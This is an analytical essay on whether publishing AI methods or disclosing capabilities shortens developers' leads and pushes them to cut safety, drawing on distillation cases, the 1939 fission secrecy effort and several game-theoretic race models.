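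Selling access to a model can also help a company's rivals, who can collect the model's answers and train their own models on them. People in the industry call this "distillation", although the word originally meant training on the probabilities a model assigns to every possible output. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least ten million exchanges, which might amount to 100 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to train its small models on R1's answers. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has made a similar accusation against Moonshot.

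Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) notes that the accusers have an interest in the matter, since American companies want Washington to regulate distillation. But there is little doubt that the technique works. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it lets a developer come close to the best models with several times less computing power, though not ten times less. The copies tend to be worse at recalling facts, and the developer still needs trial-and-error training to make its model reason well in a wide range of situations. A closed company could prevent distillation by reserving its best models for itself or for chosen customers, but it would lose sales.

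Rivals can also rediscover a method, especially once they know it works. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than earlier programs, but disclosed only an outline of the design. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. DeepMind published its full method on the same day the academics published theirs. Its paper came too late to save them most of the work, but it showed how to gain the remaining ten points.

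Several companies had reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI's Anson Ho heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, R1's release date is a poor measure of how long OpenAI's advantage over its strongest competitor lasted.

Theft is the hardest channel to assess, because a thief may leave no trace and a company that discovers a theft may not disclose it. The best-known model leak, of Meta's first Llama, happened seven days after Meta announced the model. Meta was already offering copies to approved outsiders, so the leak is little evidence of how well a company can guard weights that never leave its own computers.

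### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

Scientists have tried before to keep a dangerous discovery from a rival. In January 1939 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms could split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, would be possible if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Over the following weeks, he and several colleagues urged physicists in America, Britain and France to withhold their measurements so that Germany would not see them.

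Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who had made such measurements in New York, agreed to delay their own papers. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris was working on the same question and reported in March that fission released neutrons. When Szilard's group pressed him to hold back his next result, Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. In April his team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons for each atom split, which was too high but made a chain reaction look feasible. Two days later two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about a possible nuclear explosive, and by the end of the month officials in Berlin had called a meeting of physicists to discuss uranium.

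A second attempt in 1940 was more successful. American physicists set up a committee, led by Gregory Breit, to review papers on fission before journals printed them. By then two researchers in California had published their discovery of neptunium, a step towards finding plutonium. But Fermi and Szilard's finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor stayed secret. In Germany the physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that was less pure than he thought and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much his error mattered, since the German army may have rejected graphite mainly because it was expensive to purify.

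In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals. He guessed from this that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies later obtained details of the design, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Szilard's first attempt at secrecy failed because one capable group could publish what the others were hiding. AI companies face the same problem, as OpenAI found when DeepSeek publicly explained how to train a reasoning model. Wartime fears motivated the second attempt, and the physicists had no product to sell. That attempt also kept a difficult measurement secret after the basic idea was widely known. An AI company might likewise be able to hide the details that make a method work at large scale, even when everyone knows the method exists.

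### How much time does publishing give away?

Suppose a rival would need seven months to learn a method from former employees, a product or its own experiments. Publishing the method on the first day would shorten the leader's advantage by up to seven months. If the rival could have reproduced it in two weeks, publishing would shorten the advantage by at most two weeks. In both cases the rival must still train a new model, which might take three months whether or not the method is published.

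Publishing shortens a lead only by the time it saves rivals compared with learning the same things through other channels. For reasoning models, that was between two weeks and four months, depending on the rival and on whether the story about Anthropic is true. For AlphaFold 2, it was more than seven months, since academics had still not matched DeepMind's accuracy when the full method appeared. Open-weight models lag the leaders by three to eight months, which is roughly the most their developers could gain now if the leaders published everything, but some of that lag comes from a shortage of chips.

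These figures probably understate how well secrecy works. They come from known cases of rapid copying, so they leave out methods that rivals never discovered. The known cases also involve products whose abilities anyone could see. A technique that only makes training cheaper gives competitors much less of a hint. Nobody has taken a fair sample of secret methods and timed how long each took to reach other companies.

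The time could also be longer in the final stage of the race, the stage that worried Bostrom. A company that kept its strongest models for internal use would give its rivals no outputs to train on, and could use those models to speed up its own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the work. At twice the speed, a four-month lead represents as much progress as an eight-month lead did before. But rivals may be speeding up in the same way, and employees can still leave.

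## Does a closer race lead developers to cut safety?

A shorter lead is dangerous only if developers respond to it by taking less care. No race to superintelligence has finished yet, so philosophers, economists and political scientists have studied the question with formal models. They specify each developer's goals and options, then work out what it would choose given its rivals' choices. In most of these models, close competition makes developers less careful, but some exceptions matter for openness. A developer that is somewhat behind can be more reckless than one that has caught up, and developers that share everything at once may have no reason to hurry.

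### A simple race

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which Bostrom drew on in his 2017 paper, has *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Adding safety therefore lowers a team's score as much as losing the same amount of capability.

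The winning team's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the team chose 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because only the winner launches a system.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

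The number *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. When *µ* is large, the best team is usually so far ahead that no other team can overtake it by dropping precautions. When *µ* is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal and the least careful one wins, so they all take almost no precautions.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. (Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less, with different results.) The leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the rival must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ, so its own chance of success would be just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. Overtaking does not pay as long as

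*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. The participants' choices then form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them gains by changing only its own choice.

With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 is enough for a safety level of 0.8, because the rival would rather accept the leader's success than take the larger risk needed to prevent it. The leader wins in every case, but a smaller lead makes it choose less safety, as Bostrom feared.

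To find the overall risk, one averages over all the leads that chance might produce. The average lead is *µ*/(*n* + 1). When *µ* is at least as large as *e*, the probability of disaster is

(*µ* − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*) − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 3, this comes to 8/27, or about 30 per cent. The average lead is then 1, which would allow complete safety, but the teams are often closer than that.

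### What openness could change

Armstrong and colleagues did not model publication, so applying their numbers to it requires interpretation. If a leader shares its code, its rivals' capabilities move closer to its own, which one can represent as a smaller *µ*. When everyone knows the teams' capabilities, only the differences between them affect the result, so it doesn't matter that sharing raises the weaker teams without changing the leader. Shared code may also let new teams enter, which increases *n*. If developers expect to benefit from one another's success, *e* falls.

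| What changes | *µ* | *n* | *e* | Average lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| Shared code halves the spread of capabilities | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 52% |
| Three more teams enter | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Shared benefits halve enmity | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
| Spread and enmity both halve | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Spread halves and three more teams enter | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |

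Openness can therefore push the risk in opposite directions. For a given number of teams, the risk depends only on the ratio of the spread, *µ*, to enmity, *e*, so halving enmity cancels the effect of halving the spread. If shared code also brings in three more teams, enmity must fall from 1 to about 0.21 to return the risk to 30 per cent.

It is uncertain whether publishing code would reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues listed sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce it, along with building trust and merging projects. A company that can use its rival's next model for free has less to fear from that rival's success. But if a company publishes its methods and still keeps the profits and influence that come with winning, its rivals have about as much reason to beat it as before. Owning shares in each other, as Bostrom suggested, would change the companies' incentives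 more directly without helping any of them catch up.

The table also assumes extreme hostility between teams. Few managers would consider a competitor's safe success as bad as a disaster that might kill them and their families. With an enmity of 0.1, two teams and a *µ* of 3, the risk is only about 3 per cent. Halving the spread roughly doubles the risk, to between 6 and 7 per cent. A closer race still increases the risk, but the size of the increase depends on quantities that nobody has measured for real developers.

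### When a laggard is the greater danger

In the simple race model, the laggard never launches anything, so its own recklessness has no direct consequences, but its threat to overtake makes the leader less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which laggards can act, and finds that a close race is sometimes safer.

In their model, two states compete to be first to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, with some chance of rising a level in every period. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any risk. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, where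 *e* is the enmity between the states, and a disaster is worth −1 to both. Enmity is less than 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A state at level 1 has only one version to use, and it is at the limit of what the state understands. At level 2, the same state could get the same performance from a version with a margin of safety. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, this reduces the chance that an attempt causes a disaster from 11 per cent to 1 per cent.

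A simplified calculation shows why a laggard may gamble anyway. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits, while an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With an enmity of 0.6, waiting is worth −0.6. The attempt is worth −0.52, made up of −0.1 for the possible disaster and −0.42 for the 70 per cent chance that it fails and the laggard loses, so the laggard takes the risk. With an enmity of 0.2, waiting is worth −0.2 and the attempt −0.24, so it holds back. Even with an enmity of 0.6, it also holds back if poor technology gives it only a 2 per cent chance of winning.

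A laggard is therefore dangerous when it hates to lose and is close enough to have a chance. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is behind, but not hopelessly, and can win only by cutting a corner. If the laggard catches up, it can compete more safely and hope to win without gambling. The leader may become more reckless too, because winning quickly can prevent the laggard from causing a disaster.

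When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, catching up instead makes the race more dangerous, because the laggard waits while it is behind and begins to take risks once it draws level. If enmity is low enough, both states wait until they have mastered the technology, and the race is safe whether or not it is close. Stafford and colleagues proved these results for particular ranges of risk and rates of progress, though their computations suggest that the results hold more widely. They assumed that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, which rivals might fail to do.

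Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a similar division between leader and laggard. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Near parity, both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very bad. If one state is well ahead, the leader may pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because that is its best chance of winning. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allowed a catastrophe to be far worse for a state than losing the race. If both states consider it bad enough, both pause.

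A lead can thus make the leader safer without reducing the risk to the world. In Bostrom's example, the front-runner pauses for six months of testing. This helps only if its rival can't launch in that time. Otherwise, a desperate rival could use the pause to launch first.

Publishing code could lead such a rival to take fewer risks, but it could also create new rivals of this kind. Stafford and colleagues discuss a world in which states can no longer keep secrets from each other because hackers are better at stealing them than defenders are at protecting them. Openness would let a capable laggard catch up and act more cautiously, but it would also make hopeless laggards capable. They suspect that more competitors would also increase the risk, since each has less hope of winning safely. A state that expects its secrets to leak soon also has a reason to use its advantage while it lasts.

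Whether it is reassuring for a lagging developer to catch up depends largely on what it receives. In this model, a developer that gains knowledge gains both power and an understanding of how to use it safely. A rival that downloads model weights gains the power but little of that understanding, so it would not have the added margin of safety that makes catching up reassuring. Research papers, and especially safety methods, are closer than weights to the kind of knowledge the model assumes.

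It is hard to say which case describes AI today. Competing American companies probably mind losing to one another less than the United States and China mind losing to each other. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, so their developers are not hopelessly behind. But the dangerous kind of laggard must also be able to win with inferior technology, and nobody knows whether a developer several months behind could.

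### When developers can slow down or stop

A developer can also reduce the danger by ending or delaying its work on more powerful systems. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance their technology until each chooses to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. As the more advanced firm continues, it raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. In this model, the danger comes from developing the technology, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

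A firm that is level with its rival keeps going as long as the percentage increase in profit from a little more progress exceeds the added risk of disaster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the firms compete for shares of a market. If they split the market evenly whatever they did, they would stop after about 1.0 unit of time, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster. A firm whose rival had made no progress would continue for about 1.9 units, with a 44 per cent chance. Two firms that stay level may both continue for about 3.5 units, with a 78 per cent chance. The units and the hazard are only illustrative.

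Developers advance their technology furthest in a close race because a small improvement wins many customers when two products are nearly equal, but few when one is already much better. Fudenberg and Koh assume throughout that a better rival does not reduce a developer's proportional gain from improving its own technology. That assumption would fail in a market where a strong rival discouraged further investment.

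In this model, firms eventually stop if each can see immediately when the other has stopped. Neither loses much by stopping first, because its rival would soon follow. If firms take too long to learn that the other has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and a disaster is certain.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the best system is ahead of it. Firms can race, or they can "pace" themselves by advancing no faster than safety research.

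If the danger of getting ahead of safety is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. If the danger is high, the firms will not race indefinitely. In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, two tied firms would each get a value of 0.40 if both paced and 0.34 if both raced. But a firm that knows its rival will race regardless does better by racing too.

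The pacing equilibrium is unusual because the leader lets its rival catch up. The leader advances only as fast as safety research does, or pauses if it is already too far ahead, while the follower advances at full speed. Once they are level, they continue together. The tie is stable and safe as long as both firms expect restraint. Publishing code would bring them level sooner, but it would not create that expectation.

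Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less progress by waiting for it. With the example's other settings unchanged, if safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.5 and racing is no longer an equilibrium above 1.0. At nine tenths of that speed, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Openness that sped up safety research could therefore encourage restraint even while it narrowed leads.

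### More competitors, and nothing left to win

Both of these models have only two firms, but published work may also allow more firms to compete. The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows the number of firms to vary. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

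When more than a certain number of firms compete to build artificial general intelligence, they race even though each expects building it to do the firm more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Giving every firm in such a market more resources raises the risk. When there are fewer firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because the firms spend some of them on safety.

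Published code is like extra resources in that it saves developers from repeating one another's work. Openness might leave developers with more to spend on safety if there are only a few of them and the savings do not attract others, but many new entrants could undo that benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not model publication, and their result about splitting up an industry assumes that its total resources stay constant, whereas new companies may bring their own money and chips.

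In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) also found that more laboratories mean faster development, then asked what would happen if they published everything. In his model, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety knowledge time to accumulate, but it delays the laboratory's profits and reduces its chance of winning a commercial prize. A disaster caused by any laboratory destroys the future profits of all of them.

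Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the accumulated danger. A laboratory will accept that month only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, *π* is the value of the prize relative to the whole industry, and *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning it. If one rule held all the laboratories to the same speed, they would accept any month with *V* ≥ *r*.

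With Gan's figures for three laboratories, slowing down under a common rule must bring a benefit of 0.25 per cent a month to be worthwhile. Competition raises that threshold to about 8.3 per cent. The prize accounts for 7.5 points of that, and another half a point arises because a laboratory that slows down alone reduces only the danger from its own systems.

In Gan's model, the three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them. When he started from a 25 per cent chance instead, the common rule reduced it to about 4 per cent.

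In the main scenario, the risk rises from 53 per cent with two laboratories to 81 per cent with four. In these calculations, each new laboratory adds its own computing power but does not change the total danger at any given speed. Gan also examined cases in which each additional laboratory adds its own danger. In those cases, the laboratories did not always race harder as their number grew from one to five, but the total risk still rose.

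If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all work from the same knowledge and reach each stage together. Doing more research would give none of them a head start, so speed would no longer help a laboratory win the prize. Each laboratory's work would also speed up everyone's systems, so it would have to weigh all the danger it was adding. The requirement would fall to *V* ≥ *r*, as under the common rule, and the laboratories would slow down without a regulator.

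This appears to contradict the simple race, in which equal teams take almost no precautions, but the models differ in how a developer can win. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, equally capable teams can still compete by dropping precautions. In Gan's, every laboratory devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety and can win only by doing more research, which gives no advantage once everybody shares it. Gan's model leaves out a developer that shares all its research but skips six months of final testing to launch first. That developer could still win in Bostrom's scenario.

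Ideal openness also differs from what AI companies do. Gan points out that companies keep some of their research private and release the rest after a delay, which restores the head start. Publishing an older AI model does little to remove the prize for having the next one. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings without sharing their own. His result strengthens Bostrom's suggestion that openness could serve as a commitment to share, but only where developers cannot stop publishing when they get ahead.

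One laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk less than a common rule does. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals also slow down, but by less, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise expect a credible promise by one firm to make others more cautious. According to Gan, however, rivals may either slow down or speed up in response to a small reduction in speed, depending on the number of laboratories and the size of the prize.

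### How much does safety cost?

In all these models, safety puts a developer at a disadvantage in the race because it lowers the developer's score, takes resources from speed or requires waiting. If complete safety in the simple race lowers a team's score by *k* points instead of 1, the score becomes *c* − *ks*, and the same reasoning gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(*ke*). Halving *k* therefore has the same effect on the leader's safety level as doubling its lead.

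In the example with two teams, shared code that halves the spread of capabilities raises the risk from 30 to 52 per cent. If openness also halved how much a given level of safety slows a team down, the risk would return to 30 per cent. If safety didn't slow teams down at all, the leader would choose complete safety however small its lead. Some safety measures, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, may even make the model more useful.

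A small disadvantage can still be decisive if the winner takes everything. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. Those who skip precautions work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. If they work 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is large and near, everyone would be better off taking precautions when the risk of a setback is above 33 per cent, but precautions spread only when it is above 78 per cent. Between those figures, skipping precautions spreads even though it leaves all the developers worse off.

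Even when careless developers are only slightly faster, the formulas that Han and colleagues derive put that range at almost 0 to about 67 per cent, because a slight lead is enough to win the whole prize. Careful ones do better when the prize is distant and developers earn most of their money along the way, provided that carelessness carries enough risk of a setback or of detection. The pressure on safety thus depends on both how much precautions slow developers down and the reward for finishing just ahead.

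Real companies that delay a release for more testing do risk losing customers to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But losing some customers for a few months is much less serious than losing everything, so the models describe today's competition well only if companies believe that a short delay could lose them a lasting advantage.

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models also assume that developers judge the danger correctly. Firms in the models hold back because they understand how much a disaster would harm them. A company that underestimates the risk may race when the models predict it would hold back, however close its rival is.

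Finally, openness can change who is ahead, how many compete and what the winner gains in these models. But apart from the rate of safety research in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they leave out the main safety benefit that defenders of openness claim, which is that outsiders can study a published system and find its faults.

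## Does it make the race worse when rivals know each other's capabilities?

Disclosing capabilities changes only what rivals believe about the distance between them, whereas publishing a method helps them catch up. A company that hears of a competitor's breakthrough may speed up, give up or propose a truce. Bostrom had mixed views on disclosing capabilities, largely because of a result from the simple race model he had built with Armstrong and Shulman. Later models support that result only under certain conditions, and one suggests that secrecy about capabilities can keep a race going.

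### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues solved the simple race, in which safety lowers a team's score, under three assumptions about what the teams know when they decide how careful to be. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 3, the results are:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 4/27, about 15% |
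| Both capabilities | 8/27, about 30% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has an even chance of winning. If it lowers its safety from 1 to 0.97, its chance of winning rises by only one percentage point. But its AI becomes three points more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Since it would have won half the time anyway, this lowers its chance of winning without a disaster by 1.5 points. The loss is larger than the gain, so both teams choose complete safety.

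A weak team that knows its own capability has less reason to be careful, because it will seldom win and so seldom bear the risk. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2, or complete safety if *x* is 2 or more. The stronger team still wins, so a disaster is possible only when both teams' capabilities are below 2. This happens four times in nine, and the winner then has an average one-in-three chance of causing a disaster.

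When both capabilities are public, the leader chooses complete safety only if it is at least 1 ahead, and the gap is smaller than that in 5/9 of races. The average chance of disaster in those close races is 8/15. Even two very capable teams give up most of their precautions if they can see that they are nearly level.

This difference grows when capability counts for more. If capabilities range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 3, the risk is about 1 per cent when they are private and 10 per cent when they are public. This is because the teams are then very unlikely to both be weak, but are still fairly often close in capability.

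Adding competitors can have opposite effects depending on whether capabilities are private or public. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to about 1 per cent if capabilities are private, since the best of five teams is rarely a weak one. If capabilities are public, the risk rises from 10 to 22 per cent. The danger of published code attracting new developers may therefore depend partly on whether developers can see how well their rivals are doing.

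When enmity is low and capability matters little, the race is safer if teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 0.2 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 44 per cent when capabilities are private and 19 per cent when they are public. A leader that can see its rival's capability needs a lead of only 0.2 to be completely safe, but a team that can't would need a capability of 1.2, which is above the maximum of 1.

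The step from zero risk to 15 per cent comes from a team learning its own capability, which has little to do with openness. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were much like the ignorant teams, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies that constantly test their models know much more, so for them the relevant comparison is between 15 and 30 per cent. Both numbers are averages over many possible races. In the four races out of nine where the lead is at least 1, making capabilities public removes the danger entirely.

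### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the best score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete for a dangerous technology, and the chance that state 1 wins is

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

Here *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718) rather than enmity, and *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead determines the winner. If state 1 leads by 0.2, its chance of winning is 60 per cent when *m* is 2, 77 per cent when *m* is 6 and 98 per cent when *m* is 20.

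With capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only in the more decisive races, where *m* was above about 6. Below that, it was safer. When *m* is close to 0, the winner is almost random, so neither state gives up any safety, whatever it knows.

When rivals know each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut their precautions if they are close. In a very decisive race, the harm from close rivals is greater because a state level with its rival can almost guarantee victory with a small cut in safety. As luck becomes more important, the same cut improves a state's chances less, so closely matched states quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capabilities respond more slowly, and much of the danger among them comes from weak states that gamble without knowing how far behind they are.

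How much harm disclosure does also depends on the model's settings. When *m* is extremely high, the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues' version. With Emery-Xu and colleagues' settings, that version gives a risk of about 49 per cent whether capabilities are private or public. In the table above, disclosure doubles the risk because capability counts for more.

In this version, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests are dangerous, as they may be when several developers run powerful systems before anyone has won. Both sides then take less care, whatever they know about each other, because each side's precautions remove a smaller share of the total danger.

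A race's decisiveness can change as the technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early on, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and high near the end or when each new version improves on a proven design. For example, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but later in the war American officials could forecast fairly accurately when their bombs would be ready. On this reasoning, it is best to reveal capabilities early and keep them private towards the end, which is close to Bostrom's advice of "openness for now".

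Nobody has estimated *m* for AI. Larger training runs have improved language models fairly predictably, which suggests that *m* is high, but new techniques such as reasoning training have also changed which developers lead. In the model, both states know *m*, but real developers may misjudge it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can make developers take risks that would gain them little.

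### Rockets, missiles and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War technology races, and use Sputnik as their example of publicity making close rivals hurry. The United States knew in 1957 that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given the American programme a low priority. He changed his mind after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October. An American launch failed in December, and the first successful one came in January 1958.

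Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race to build intercontinental missiles as an example of the danger of secrecy, and suggest it might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed what it had. Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength, and the US Air Force privately believed America was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. But the American arsenal grew to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the growth came after the United States learned the truth. Some of those missiles may already have been on order, but ignorance of Soviet strength can't fully explain the buildup.

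Two nuclear examples differ in what rivals knew. South Africa secretly built six weapons between 1979 and 1990, and no rival responded with a programme of its own. Argentina and Brazil could probably have built weapons but stayed out of a race in which everyone knew how far ahead the nuclear powers were. But South Africa's neighbours may have lacked the means to respond, and countries without nuclear weapons also faced the threat of retaliation if they tried to get them.

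These cases show that news about a rival can change a government's priorities. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because they are mostly about how fast states built things rather than which precautions they dropped. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many others. They also have only one case for each combination of gap size (large or small) and type of capabilities (public or private), and the countries differed in many other ways.

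Their account of the atomic bomb contains a more direct argument for disclosure, which is that people can fear an imagined competitor as much as a real one. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. American officials continued towards the first test while some of the project's physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be improbable.

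### A warning can also be news of progress

A company may reveal its capabilities without meaning to when it warns people about a danger. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) modelled a laboratory that finds proof that its AI can do something harmful, such as break into widely used software. Publishing a warning lets defenders protect themselves, but because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, a rival may infer from the warning that it is falling behind and start its next training run sooner.

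The model uses these quantities:

- *q* is the probability that a laboratory with proof of a danger is advanced.
- *u* is the rival's threshold. It gains by speeding up only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is above *u*.
- *K*_L and *K*_H are what the laboratory loses if the rival speeds up. An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to protect, so it loses *K*_H, which is larger than *K*_L.
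- *b* is what the laboratory gains from warning, including its own benefit from a lower risk of accidents and any outside reward.

Preparing a warning also has a cost, which varies at random between 0 and some maximum. If *q* is no greater than *u*, warnings never cause the rival to speed up. If *q* is greater, the rival speeds up after a warning with probability *b*/*b*†, or always if *b* exceeds *b*†, where

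*b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*_H − *K*_L) / (*q* − *u*).

If *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.4, *K*_L = 1 and *K*_H = 2, then *b*† is 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8. The rival speeds up after half of all warnings if *b* is 1.4, and after three quarters if *b* rises to 2.1. The table also assumes a maximum reporting cost of 5.

| | *b* = 1.4 | *b* = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn when they find a danger | 8% | 12% |
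| Other laboratories that warn when they find a danger | 18% | 27% |
| Rival's belief, after a warning, that the laboratory is advanced | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 50% | 75% |

The rival responds only some of the time because neither always speeding up nor never speeding up is stable. Suppose *b* is 1.4. If the rival always sped up, advanced laboratories would lose 2 by warning and gain at most 1.4, so they would stay silent. Only less advanced laboratories would publish warnings, and the rival would have no reason to chase them. If the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. A warning would then mean a 60 per cent chance that the competitor was advanced, which is enough to make chasing worthwhile. In the only stable outcome, just enough advanced laboratories stay silent to bring that chance down to 40 per cent, the rival's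 threshold for speeding up.

Rewarding laboratories for warning the public can therefore make their rivals speed up more often. Raising *b* from 1.4 to 2.1 produces 50% more warnings, but the rival also responds to a larger share of them, so it speeds up 2.25 times as often. Someone who checked only the warnings' accuracy or the mix of laboratories publishing them would notice no change.

Requiring laboratories to publish every dangerous finding would reveal more. The rival's belief after a warning would be 0.6, and the rival would always speed up. Defenders would also hear about every danger, including those that advanced laboratories now have the strongest reason to conceal.

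Warnings still lower the overall risk if the protection they bring outweighs the danger from a faster rival. In Ding's illustration, a warning removes 3 percentage points of accident risk and a rival that speeds up adds 4, so warnings help if the rival speeds up less than 75 per cent of the time. Combined with the example above, these figures mean that each warning lowers the risk by 1 point on average when *b* is 1.4 and has no net effect when *b* is 2.1. If the reward *b* is any higher, warnings increase the overall risk.

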